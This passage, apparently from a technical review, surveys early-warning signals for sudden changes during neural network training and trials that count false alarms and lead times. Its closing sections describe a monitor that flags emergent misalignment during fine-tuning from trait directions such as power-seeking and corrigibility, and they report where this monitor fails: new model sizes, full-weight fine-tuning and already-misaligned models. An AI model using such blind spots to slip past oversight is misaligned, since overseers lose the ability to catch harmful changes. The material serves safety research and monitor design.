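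A detector with a stricter limit on false alarms would be slower. At an average run length of 10,000 readings, a training run with 500 readings has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The bound on delay for a shift of one standard deviation is then about 18 readings, or 1,800 steps. Adding the spacing and the estimation time gives about 2,020 steps, slightly longer than the third stage. This is only a rough guide because a steady fall differs from a sudden shift. A larger change would be quicker to detect.

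Taking readings more often does not help much unless the monitor also gets more computation. A monitor that takes a reading every 10 steps instead of every 100 might use a tenth as many chains for each one. If the noise comes mainly from sampling, each reading is then about three times as noisy and provides a tenth as much evidence. The detector needs ten times as many readings, so detection takes the same number of training steps. Shorter gaps reduce only the delay from checkpoint spacing.

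### Newer estimators

Recent work has made LLC estimates more reliable, but it has not clearly made them cheap enough for frequent readings.

Adapting the size of the sampling steps to each parameter can make LLC estimates more accurate. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters, using deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose true LLC can be calculated. The most accurate estimates came from samplers that adapt their steps the way the common training methods RMSProp and Adam do. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind on transformers. Better accuracy could allow shorter chains, and so less computation per reading, but researchers would still need to choose settings. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that theory does not guarantee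 that SGLD converges, and that calibrating it can take a lot of computation. Its own exact method works only for models with two parameters.

Other new methods aim at accuracy and probably take more computation. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) corrects for the choice of temperature by fitting a curve to results at several temperatures, so it needs a sample for each temperature or a way to reuse samples. Cai's variance method needs repeated evaluations of the loss at each sampled setting.

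Ji and colleagues calculate the main part of the estimate, the soft count of steep directions, without sampling. They use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. Their numerical method takes 32 steps for each random starting vector and gives the count at any temperature. They applied it to all 144 attention heads and other components of Pythia-1B at all 154 public checkpoints. When the parameters stayed close enough to the checkpoint to preserve the predictions, the next correction was typically about 0.03% of the total.

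This method has no step size to tune and no chains that can diverge, which would suit a live monitor. However, Ji and colleagues do not test it as a detector, and their results give some reason for caution. They identified 26 components that help the model match brackets, and measured how much removing each of the model's components changed its predictions. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this effect had a rank correlation with changes in the soft count of only 0.09 for the 26 bracket components, compared with 0.47 for the other 118. The bracket components mostly grew stronger in directions that were already steep, which changes the count only slightly.

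The ordinary SGLD estimate, which moved the weights much too far by the paper's standard, tracked one development that none of the local measures did. It had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the most recent open bracket was. Some of the LLC's value as a developmental signal may therefore come from the sampler moving the weights so far, and a strictly local estimate that takes less compute could lose that value.

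## Signals that may move before the transition

A detector that monitors the loss or the LLC cannot raise an alarm until that signal changes. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that change earlier, while the network's behaviour still looks the same. Some candidates come from the physics of tipping points and others from studies of networks that grok. In the runs tested, most of them changed before the transition, but few researchers have checked how often they also change when no transition follows.

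### Critical slowing down

A ball in a bowl, disturbed by random knocks, illustrates critical slowing down. As the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each knock. It therefore wanders further from the centre, and its position at one moment becomes a better guide to its position at the next.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use it to study a system of ocean currents. Near its resting value μ, they describe a fluctuating quantity X with

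dX = −α(X − μ)dt + σ dB

Here σ dB is the random disturbances and α is the strength of the restoring force. A disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in time 1/α. The variance of X is σ²/(2α), and the correlation between readings a time Δt apart is e^(−αΔt). The next table uses σ = 1 and Δt = 1.

| Restoring force α | Recovery time | Variance | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
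| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 25 | 0.98 |

In a neural network, the curvature of the loss can supply the restoring force. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter w as (a/2)w² + w⁴/4. While a is positive, the minimum is at w = 0 and the curvature there is a. As a falls toward zero, the loss flattens around the minimum and the fluctuations in w grow. Once a is negative, the minimum splits into two that move gradually away from zero, reaching ±0.1 when a is −0.01. The transition is therefore continuous, and the variance of w grows before it happens.

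Now suppose the loss has two separate valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, each with a curvature of 1. The network sits in the left valley while the right one slowly deepens. Because the left valley keeps its shape, the variance stays at 0.5 until a chance run of noisy updates carries the network over the ridge. The behaviour then changes abruptly, with no warning in the fluctuations.

Some abrupt changes do give a warning, because the old valley disappears. In the ocean model, for example, α falls to zero as the current state stops being stable. But random knocks can still tip the system early. In simulations by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen that measured variance over 50-year windows, the warning was reliable only from about 60 to 20 years before the critical point. Before that, the increase in variance was too small to distinguish from chance, and after that, a random jump was likely before the increase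 could be measured. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* also cautions that the classical theory describes continuous transitions and applies less directly to abrupt ecological shifts.

The measurements also take a long time. If α falls from 1 to 0.25, the formula in the ocean study gives a window of about 69 times the original recovery time to detect the higher variance with 95% confidence. A network that originally recovers from a disturbance in 100 steps would need about 6,900 steps of readings, and α would have to stay roughly constant throughout.

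Even when variance and autocorrelation rise as predicted, they may be poor predictors. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five bee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a collapsing colony above a surviving one, so 0.5 is chance. With daily temperatures, the trend in variance scored 0.32 and the trend in autocorrelation 0.48. The simplest measure, a falling average temperature, did best at 0.57. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, but the comparison with surviving colonies shows why control runs matter.

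Changes in learning rate or batch size can also produce false signals. In plain gradient descent, the restoring force per step is the curvature multiplied by the learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles the recovery time in steps even if the loss landscape has not changed. A smaller batch raises the variance.

### Losses that begin to move together

In 2026 Hennick and Corlouer proposed a signal based on many losses instead of one. They call it the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after an object in quantum physics. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* had already applied a similar idea to ecosystems. The version meant for use during training works like this:

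1. Choose a fixed set of examples, called the probe set.
2. At regular intervals, record the loss on each example separately, and keep only the most recent readings.
3. For every pair of examples i and j, calculate the covariance of their losses over this window, which is the average of (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ) × (ℓⱼ − mean of ℓⱼ).
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each one measures how strongly the losses fluctuate along one shared pattern.

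The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues λ. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is roughly the number of patterns that account for most of the fluctuation.

If a probe set has two examples whose losses fluctuate independently, each with a variance of 1, both eigenvalues of the loss covariance matrix are 1, the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 2. If the losses instead have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The spectral heat capacity rises to 0.81 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.1, because the two losses now mostly rise and fall together.

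The spectral heat capacity also depends on the size of the fluctuations. If the standard deviation of the noise in both correlated losses doubles, the eigenvalues become 7.6 and 0.4 and the spectral heat capacity rises 16-fold, while the participation ratio stays the same. A change in batch size or learning rate could therefore look like a warning of a transition.

A signal may appear before the transition because a new ability helps with many examples at once. A small parameter movement δ changes the loss on example i by about gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ is that example's gradient. If the optimiser starts to move along a direction that affects a group of examples in the same way, their losses begin to fluctuate together. This can happen before the parameters have moved far enough for the ability to work, and therefore before the average loss has clearly fallen.

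Hennick and Corlouer prove results that support using the spectral heat capacity as a precursor. The results depend partly on the breakdown of the linear approximation above, and the argument assumes that the optimiser behaves normally, so that its recent path covers the directions in which the network is learning. They have no such guarantee for the participation ratio, which they use to describe the transition. If the spectral heat capacity rises before the participation ratio, one direction probably dominates from the start, while the reverse order probably means that several directions are becoming active together.

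Some jumps still come without warning. In one kind, the network has to find a narrow valley in the loss landscape and then moves quickly along the valley floor. The losses begin to fluctuate together as the network turns toward the valley. An alarm at that point detects a jump that has already begun, though the alarm may still come before any visible improvement.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear steps), grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model harmful more generally. The spectral heat capacity worked as an early signal in all four settings without separate tuning. In the deep linear networks, the losses fluctuated together before the network strengthened the new direction. However, they tested almost only transitions that they could reproduce and locate by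 other means, so the tests do not give a false-alarm rate.

### Gradual learning and the choice of probe set

Gradual learning can raise the same signal. Suppose the losses on two examples have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both fall by 0.02 per reading for 20 readings. The decline raises one eigenvalue from 0.010 to about 0.037 and leaves the other at 0.010, so the spectral heat capacity rises. This happens because the shared trend counts as shared fluctuation.

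Subtracting a fitted trend has the same drawback here as it does for the average loss. A higher threshold would ignore slow learning, but then the threshold determines what counts as a transition. Confusing gradual learning with a transition may not matter much for safety monitoring, because a dangerous ability that develops gradually is worth detecting too. But it matters for false alarms, since a network is learning something gradually for most of its training.

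The probe set is a more serious limitation. If a new ability affects 0.5% of examples, a random probe set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. It has a 74% chance of containing fewer than two, the minimum needed for losses to move together. Random probe sets work for modular arithmetic because a few hundred examples represent the whole task. They are much less likely to work for a language model, which learns many rare skills.

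Researchers can instead choose examples of the ability they are worried about. This makes the signal much stronger, but they have to know what to look for. For a broad tendency such as deception, they would also have to guess which situations reveal it. Hennick and Corlouer point out that this problem affects any interpretable method of detecting transitions, because no method can detect a change in behaviour that does not show up in its data.

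The method takes little computation compared with estimating the LLC, because each reading needs only the losses on the probe set, with no gradients or parameter sampling. But the window has to fill before the first reading, and after a change it still contains losses from before the change, which delays the alarm.

### The commutator defect

Several signals for grokking measure the network's geometry directly. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same parameters, the method takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B. It then starts again and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is

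D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ × ‖η g_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point.

For a one-parameter example, let the loss on batch A be w²/2 and the loss on batch B be 3(w − 1)²/2, with w = 2 and learning rate η = 0.1. A gradient step on A and then B gives w = 1.56, and the reverse order gives w = 1.53. The difference of 0.03, divided by the product of the first step lengths, 0.2 and 0.3, gives a defect of 0.5. If both losses were linear, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. A high defect indicates a curved landscape.

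Each reading is the median of five such comparisons on fresh batches. The onset is the first reading that is above 20 and also above ten times the baseline. The baseline is the median of the first three readings. This rule needs only past data, unlike most of the dating rules used for finished runs. A comparison takes four gradient computations, so a reading every 100 steps adds about 20% to the gradient computations in training.

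The study tested small transformers on translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (SCAN) and on predicting how deeply nested each bracket in a sequence is. The onset came before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did. The rule detected no onset in the remaining SCAN run. The next table shows four of the SCAN runs.

| Learning rate | Onset | Generalisation | Lead time |
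|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 |

For SCAN, the study fits the lead time with the law

lead time ≈ 0.149 × T^1.18

where T is the step of generalisation. The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.99, but much of this is automatic. The lead time is T minus the onset, and because the onset nearly always comes early, the lead time is close to T. The formula also breaks down for slow runs. Above about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead time longer than the whole period before generalisation.

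The law can't be used to forecast either, because it needs T as an input. In the second and third rows of the table, the alarm comes at the same step, but generalisation follows 2,500 steps later in one run and 14,500 steps later in the other. The alarm suggests that generalisation may come, but not when.

Interventions give some evidence that the geometry affects generalisation. When the researcher removed the part of each gradient outside the main directions of training, the network took about 28,500 steps to generalise on SCAN, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs. The same intervention prevented generalisation in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. Adding noise that raised the defect brought generalisation on SCAN forward to about 8,500 steps, but a similar intervention, a single large push, stopped the network from generalising within the allotted steps. In modular arithmetic,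 raising the defect had no effect. Movement outside the main directions therefore seems necessary for grokking in these tasks, but a high defect doesn't guarantee it.

The study reports lead times only for runs that generalised, and compares these runs with runs without weight decay, the steady shrinking of the parameters that grokking usually depends on. In the modular arithmetic experiments, curvature still grew 30- to 50-fold in the runs that did not grok. This meets the tenfold condition, and would also meet the other condition if the baseline was above about 0.7. Only the grokking runs showed a strong alignment between the defect and the directions of learning. A detector would need to use that alignment, or a stricter threshold, to tell the groups apart.

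### Distances between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a signal based on how the network groups its inputs. In modular addition, all pairs of numbers with the same answer belong to one class. The inter/intra-class distance ratio uses the network's internal representation of each held-out example, just before the final layer:

ratio = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance from an example to its own class centre

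Suppose one class has examples at 0 and 2 on a line, and another has examples at 3 and 5. The centres are 3 apart and each example is 1 from its centre, so the ratio of the squared distances is 9. If the examples move halfway toward their centres, the ratio becomes 36. The detector records the ratio at step 3,000 as a baseline and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times that baseline.

Across eight runs of modular multiplication with different random starting points, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, or 950 steps on average. The size of the weights, another common signal, gave an alarm 450 steps too late on average. Lead times were much longer on a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, where the alarm came at step 5,400 and generalisation at step 20,200.

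The lead disappeared when the network had more training data, as single runs at each setting show.

| Share of examples used for training | Alarm | Generalisation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala attributes this to the representation reorganising at almost the same time as the network generalises when data is plentiful. The baseline probably also contributes, because in the 40% run the detector took it at the same step as generalisation. The ratio had presumably already risen by then, and the detector needed a further 2.5-fold increase.

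An alarm also doesn't show that the network is ready to use. When Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after the alarm, their held-out accuracy was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. In other runs, he changed the training settings at the alarm. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed generalisation from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented it within 20,000 steps in two of three runs. These results show that training after the alarm still affects whether and when the network generalises. They are weaker evidence that the ratio tracks the cause of grokking, because the same changes at another step might have had the same effect.

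The ratio needs labelled held-out examples, which can also be used to measure held-out loss directly. That loss would be a natural signal to compare with the ratio, but Golwala compared it with the size of the weights and a smoothed gradient instead. Computing the ratio for this small model takes 136 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 for a training step, so computing it every 100 steps adds about 41% to training time.

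Golwala did not test the ratio on control runs that never generalise. The closest cases are the two runs he prevented from generalising, and the alarm had already gone off in both.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) includes better controls for a related measure. Some of its 95 runs encouraged the network to form the true classes, others applied the same pressure toward a shuffled structure, and others matched only the norm. In the first group, held-out examples of the same class became more alike thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. Little or no task-relevant grouping formed until late in the shuffled runs, and none formed in the norm-matched runs.

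The study also measured how far the network's representations of numbers had turned into a few regular waves, a structure that networks use for modular arithmetic. No run completed this change without generalising, so an alarm triggered by completion would have had no false alarms in these runs. However, it would have come at about the same time as the jump in accuracy. An alarm triggered by a partial change would have come earlier, but its false-alarm rate can't be determined from the result for completed changes.

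### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions the network's internal activity uses. They calculate the covariance of the activity just before the final layer on 512 training examples, and divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares p. The normalised spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p / ln d

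where d is the number of dimensions. It is 1 if the activity spreads equally over all dimensions and 0 if it lies along a single one. With four dimensions and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 0.68. The calculation needs no labels and adds less than 1% to training time.

In ten runs of a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network generalised. The researchers describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that a run crosses about 1,020 steps before generalising. But this threshold is the average at generalisation, so a run that generalises with above-average entropy has not yet crossed it. In a repeat experiment, three of five runs had not crossed it when they generalised.

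The 1,020-step lead comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm after a fall of more than 0.05 within five readings. The rule uses only past data. It raised an alarm before generalisation in all ten runs on modular addition, but in only five of ten on permutations. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to how soon the permutation networks generalise, which leaves little time for a window of 1,000 steps.

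They also use the entropy to forecast the time remaining, with

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

An entropy of 0.70 gives a forecast of about 4,700 steps until generalisation. Individual forecasts have a 95% interval of roughly 6,000 steps in either direction, so the wait could be anywhere from zero to more than 10,000 steps. The reported average error of about 4% is much smaller because it is measured just before generalisation, when little remains to forecast. The reported warning of about 12,000 steps is counted from when the forecast first came within 20% of the true step, and nobody can identify that point until the network has generalised.

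To test whether the fall in entropy matters, the researchers mixed each example's internal activity with 10% of another example's during training, which kept the entropy high. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps. They acknowledge that the mixing may have disturbed training in other ways.

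Tests of the entropy signal included networks that did not generalise, and the results were mixed. In the experiment that held the weights to their usual size, two of 30 transformers failed to generalise within 50,000 steps, and neither one's entropy crossed the threshold. But when the researchers trained a simpler network without attention, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 as its activity concentrated in a few directions that were useless for the task. That is far below the threshold calibrated on transformers, which would have given a false alarm, since the network had not generalised after 80,000 steps.

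### Early oscillations in the loss

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes predicting grokking from the strength of oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps. The method filters out the smooth decline in the loss and measures the variance of what remains. It needs only the training loss, and the aim was to save computation by abandoning unpromising runs early.

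Notsawo and colleagues trained transformers for 10,000 steps with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and found that a map of early oscillation strength resembled a map of final accuracy. Some settings did not generalise in that time, so the comparison covers both outcomes. But this resemblance does not provide a threshold or a false-alarm rate. They also found that high learning rates increase oscillations without directly leading to grokking, so anyone using the signal would first have to separate oscillations caused by a high learning rate from those associated with grokking.

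A network that has not generalised by step 10,000 may still generalise later. The researchers tried to address this by fitting a curve that predicts the step of generalisation from the amount of training data, then counting a run as a failure if it had not generalised within 1,000 steps after the predicted step. Any study of false alarms in grokking needs a cutoff of this kind.

### Measures that keep changing after grokking

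Some measures of structure move mainly after the transition. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the table of vectors that represent the input numbers. Effective rank is e raised to the table's unnormalized spectral entropy (not divided by ln d), so a table that uses ten directions equally has an effective rank of 10.

In small networks that learned modular addition and multiplication, the rank kept falling long after test accuracy reached 90%. At generalisation it was typically three to five times its final value, and it took a median of 17,000 to 18,000 more steps to come close to that value, about as long as the network had taken to generalise. Two groups of networks trained with slightly different weight sizes had ranks of 46 and 48 at generalisation, but after 200,000 steps their ranks were 42 and 12 respectively.

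Setting a detector's threshold from finished networks may make its alarm too late. If finished networks have a rank near 12, an alarm at that level would come thousands of steps after the ability appeared. Training for a long time does not always solve the problem, because in some runs the rank settled near 22 and later fell again to about 4.

The timing also depends on the architecture. Truong compared two transformers that differed only in LayerNorm, which rescales the network's internal activity. Without LayerNorm, 87% of the fall in rank came before generalisation, compared with only 25% with it. Rank could therefore give early warning of generalisation in the transformer without LayerNorm but mostly confirm it in the other. The comparison used few runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

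Truong's audit does not test rank as an alarm. It excludes networks that did not fully generalise before comparing the timing, because a rank that never falls has no meaningful settling time. That is sensible for studying the delay, but a detector's false-alarm rate depends on those networks. The Hankel-DMD residual, an error from a linear model of the training trajectory, is an exception among recent grokking signals because researchers have scored it on runs with and without grokking.

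## Trials that count false alarms and lead time

Three studies from 2026 ran a monitor on training runs with and without a change, so they can show how often it gives false alarms and when it reacts. The changes are grokking, the loss of learned features in an image model, and emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. The studies used few runs, with at most 13 runs without the change in each study's main test.

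### Fitting a linear model to a grokking run

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Ziyue Wang, Yufeng Ying and Takafumi Kanamori monitored small transformers that were learning addition modulo 97. Each network saw 40% of the table and trained for up to 6,000 steps. With a weight decay of 1, the networks reached 99% accuracy on unseen sums near step 3,400 on average. The monitor works like this:

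1. Every two steps, record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. The 5% quantile is the value that 5% of the examples fall below.
3. Join several consecutive sets of quantiles into one long vector ξ, so that each vector describes recent movement as well as the current state. This is the "Hankel" part of the method's name.
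4. In each window of 500 steps, find the matrix A that best predicts each vector from the one before, by minimising the sum of ‖ξₜ₊₁ − Aξₜ‖². This is dynamic mode decomposition (DMD).
5. Keep the ten main patterns of growth, decay and oscillation in A, and use them to reconstruct the whole window from its first vector.

The signal is the residual, the size of the reconstruction error relative to the data:

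residual = √(Σ‖ξₜ − ξ̂ₜ‖²) / √(Σ‖ξₜ‖²)

where ξ̂ₜ is the reconstructed vector.

Quantiles keep information that an average loses. If half the examples have a log-probability of −0.1 and the other half −3.9, the average is −2, the same as if every example were at −2, but the quantiles differ.

A series of single numbers shows why the residual rises. The series 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 halves at every reading, so the rule "multiply by 0.5" reproduces it exactly and the residual is zero. In the series 8, 4, 2, 2, 2, the halving stops partway. The best single multiplier is about 0.55, which gives 8, 4.4, 2.4, 1.3, 0.7 and a residual of 0.16. The full method can follow more complicated movement, but its single linear rule still fits a window well only if the network keeps changing in the same way throughout.

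Such a shift can also occur without grokking. The highest residuals came from runs without weight decay, which did not generalise within 6,000 steps. Their peak residual averaged 0.78, compared with 0.63 in runs with a weight decay of 1. The researchers therefore compared each run with its own baseline. Their rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times that baseline in two consecutive windows. A live monitor can calculate a residual only when its window is complete, so it needs 1,000 steps of readings to cover both windows.

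### Results at three thresholds

The main test used new random seeds. Five runs grokked and 12 did not. An alarm counted as a true positive only if it came before the network reached 99% accuracy.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times the baseline | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1,774 steps |
| Two windows in a row above 10 times (chosen rule) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1,068 steps |
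| One window above 20 times | 0.40 | 0.25 | not reported |

The loosest rule detected all five transitions but also raised an alarm in 11 of the 12 other runs. The strictest rule missed three transitions. The chosen rule detected four and gave six false alarms, so most of its alarms were wrong. If only one run in ten grokked and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 15% of the alarms would be correct.

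On a second set of runs, from seeds the researchers had used before, the chosen rule raised almost no alarms, with none before grokking in the five runs that grokked and none in the 11 that did not. The two sets used the same task and kind of network, so the right multiple of the baseline evidently varies even between seeds.

Some of the false alarms may have been early rather than wrong. A run counted as non-grokking if it had not generalised by step 6,000, but some networks without weight decay generalise only after step 500,000. Howe calls such controls budget-censored and notes that they legitimately trigger alarms. To tell early alarms from false ones, researchers would need longer runs or networks that cannot learn the task.

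The residual seems to mark periods when the network is fragile. The same small random change to the weights disturbed accuracy about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones, although this comparison used only nine runs. Halving the learning rate when the alarm sounded did not reliably speed up grokking, and it stopped one network in ten from grokking at all. Halving the rate at a fixed or random step caused no such failures.

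### Why a ranking score of 0.93 is not enough

The residual also had an AUROC of 0.93 on the main test, meaning that it ranked the run that grokked above the run that did not in 56 of the 5 × 12 = 60 possible pairs. That sounds much better than giving false alarms in half of the control runs.

Researchers can rank finished runs against each other without a threshold, but someone monitoring a single run has to rely on a threshold chosen beforehand. If every residual in a new set of runs were ten times smaller, the ranking would stay the same, but a fixed threshold could miss everything.

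The ranking also leaves out time. The fifth run that grokked set off an alarm 226 steps too late, so it counted as a miss in the table, but it can still raise the AUROC. The chosen rule's results could not lie on a ranking curve with an area of 0.93, because a run that truly ranked below six of the 12 controls would put at least six pairs in the wrong order, making the area at most 0.90.

A signal's score depends on whether it is used to rank finished runs or to raise an alarm during training. Ranking 22 runs by their highest residual gave an AUROC of only 0.41, which is worse than chance, while ranking them by the total size of the weights gave 0.98. The researchers also chose an alarm threshold for each signal on the old seeds, aiming for a false positive rate of 50%. On the new runs, the weight-size alarm never sounded, but the residual gave a warning in three of the four runs that grokked,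 with a median lead of about 270 steps.

### CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on a known decline

The second trial, by Kakati, tests detectors on small image models that abruptly lose part of what they have learned. Because this internal change is a loss rather than the arrival of an ability, the trial does not show how the detectors would perform on something like induction heads.

Of the 41 test runs, 28 declined and 13 did not. Kakati scored only 26 of the declines, because the other two began too close to the end of the monitored period. For each of the network's two versions, he trained four control runs on a distribution of shapes under which no network declined. For every signal and detector, he set the threshold 10% above the highest value that the detector reached in any of the four control runs.

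Kakati prepared the signals in two ways. In the first, he measured each run against its own average and spread between epochs 30 and 60. Seven of the 26 declines began in that period, so the baselines for those runs already included part of the change the detectors had to find. In the second, he took the change in a signal over ten epochs, subtracted the median change in the control runs at the same epoch, and divided by the controls' usual variation. This removes drift that every run shares, such as the effect of a falling learning rate, but he designed it after seeing the results of the first.

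An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset, before or after. The next table shows the best result for each of several signals across all detectors and both preparations.

| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, the part of the loss that keeps the outputs spread out | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, how quickly the strength of the feature directions falls off | 9 | 5 |
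| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| RankMe, a measure of how many directions the features use | 6 | not listed |
| Training loss | 4 | not listed |

The figure of nine of 26 is optimistic because Kakati tested more than 150 combinations of signal, detector and preparation, and the table lists only the best. Some would do fairly well by luck, and a person monitoring a new run would not know which to choose.

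The failures probably come more from the signals than from the detectors, because the same detectors and the same four controls worked with a signal that responded clearly to the change. That signal was a version of one of the others that Kakati had computed by mistake, and it requires knowing the factors behind the images. With CUSUM or EWMA, it gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs.

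The trial gives little information about exact timing. After epoch 20, the program saved a checkpoint only every ten epochs, or 5,000 training steps. An alarm counted as timely could be one reading early, on time or one reading late, and Kakati reports no lead times.

### Monitoring fine-tuning for emergent misalignment

Nghiem and colleagues monitored language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during fine-tuning on potentially harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in each model's internal activity for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the model's average activity under the two sets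 of instructions.

During fine-tuning, the monitor does the following every ten steps:

1. It runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and averages the internal activity.
2. It measures how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since the start.
3. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, uses the seven movements to estimate the share of the model's answers that are misaligned.
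4. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

The researchers trained the random forest on four datasets, which included insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics problems. They tested it on three others, containing number sequences, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Four models, three datasets and three random seeds gave 36 runs with 13 checkpoints each, 468 in total. At 217 of these checkpoints, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

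The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged five of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 2%. The next table compares it with monitors that use other signals.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
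| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. The same method missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality.

### A median lead of zero

The monitor is accurate but gives almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead was zero steps and the average was 0.4. Leads ranged from −10 steps (one checkpoint late) to 20 steps (two checkpoints early).

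This follows largely from the design. The random forest learned to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm uses the same 6% threshold as the event, so a perfect estimate would give zero lead time. A lower alarm threshold, or a model trained to predict the rate several checkpoints later, might give more warning, but probably with more false alarms.

The date of the event is also uncertain by about as much as the lead times. Nghiem and colleagues measured the rate from 72 answers per checkpoint, so a model crossed the threshold when five answers were misaligned instead of four. At a true rate of 6%, the measured rate varies by about three percentage points by chance alone.

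An alarm that coincides with the change can still be useful if someone has saved earlier checkpoints. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined fine-tuning on insecure code, with checkpoints saved every five steps. In five of the seven cases where misalignment emerged, an earlier checkpoint avoided it and kept at least 90% of the performance on the intended task. The researchers found these checkpoints by testing the models' answers, but a monitor that takes little compute could indicate which checkpoints to test.

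### Controls and transfer in the misalignment trial

None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off an alarm, but all 12 used the number sequences, which barely moved the models' internal activity. A dataset on extreme sports provided a better control. For every reckless answer, the researchers produced a safe answer to the same question, and they fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two sets. Safe fine-tuning moved the activity of two of the models about 70% as far as harmful fine-tuning did, yet the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, and every miss was close to the threshold.

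The monitor transfers less well to new settings. With a random forest trained on the smaller models, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but none of those of Phi-4, which is the same size. Training a new random forest on the Qwen model's own runs reduced the misses to 16%. The monitor missed about 22% when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the original models instead of a small added set. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start. Each new setting may therefore need its own labelled fine-tuning runs, which take far more computation than the monitoring.

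Superficial features of the training data can also affect when misalignment appears, and an internal signal that tracks its onset in one setting may not do so in another. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. A sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones.

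### The three trials compared

| | Grokking | Lost image features | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
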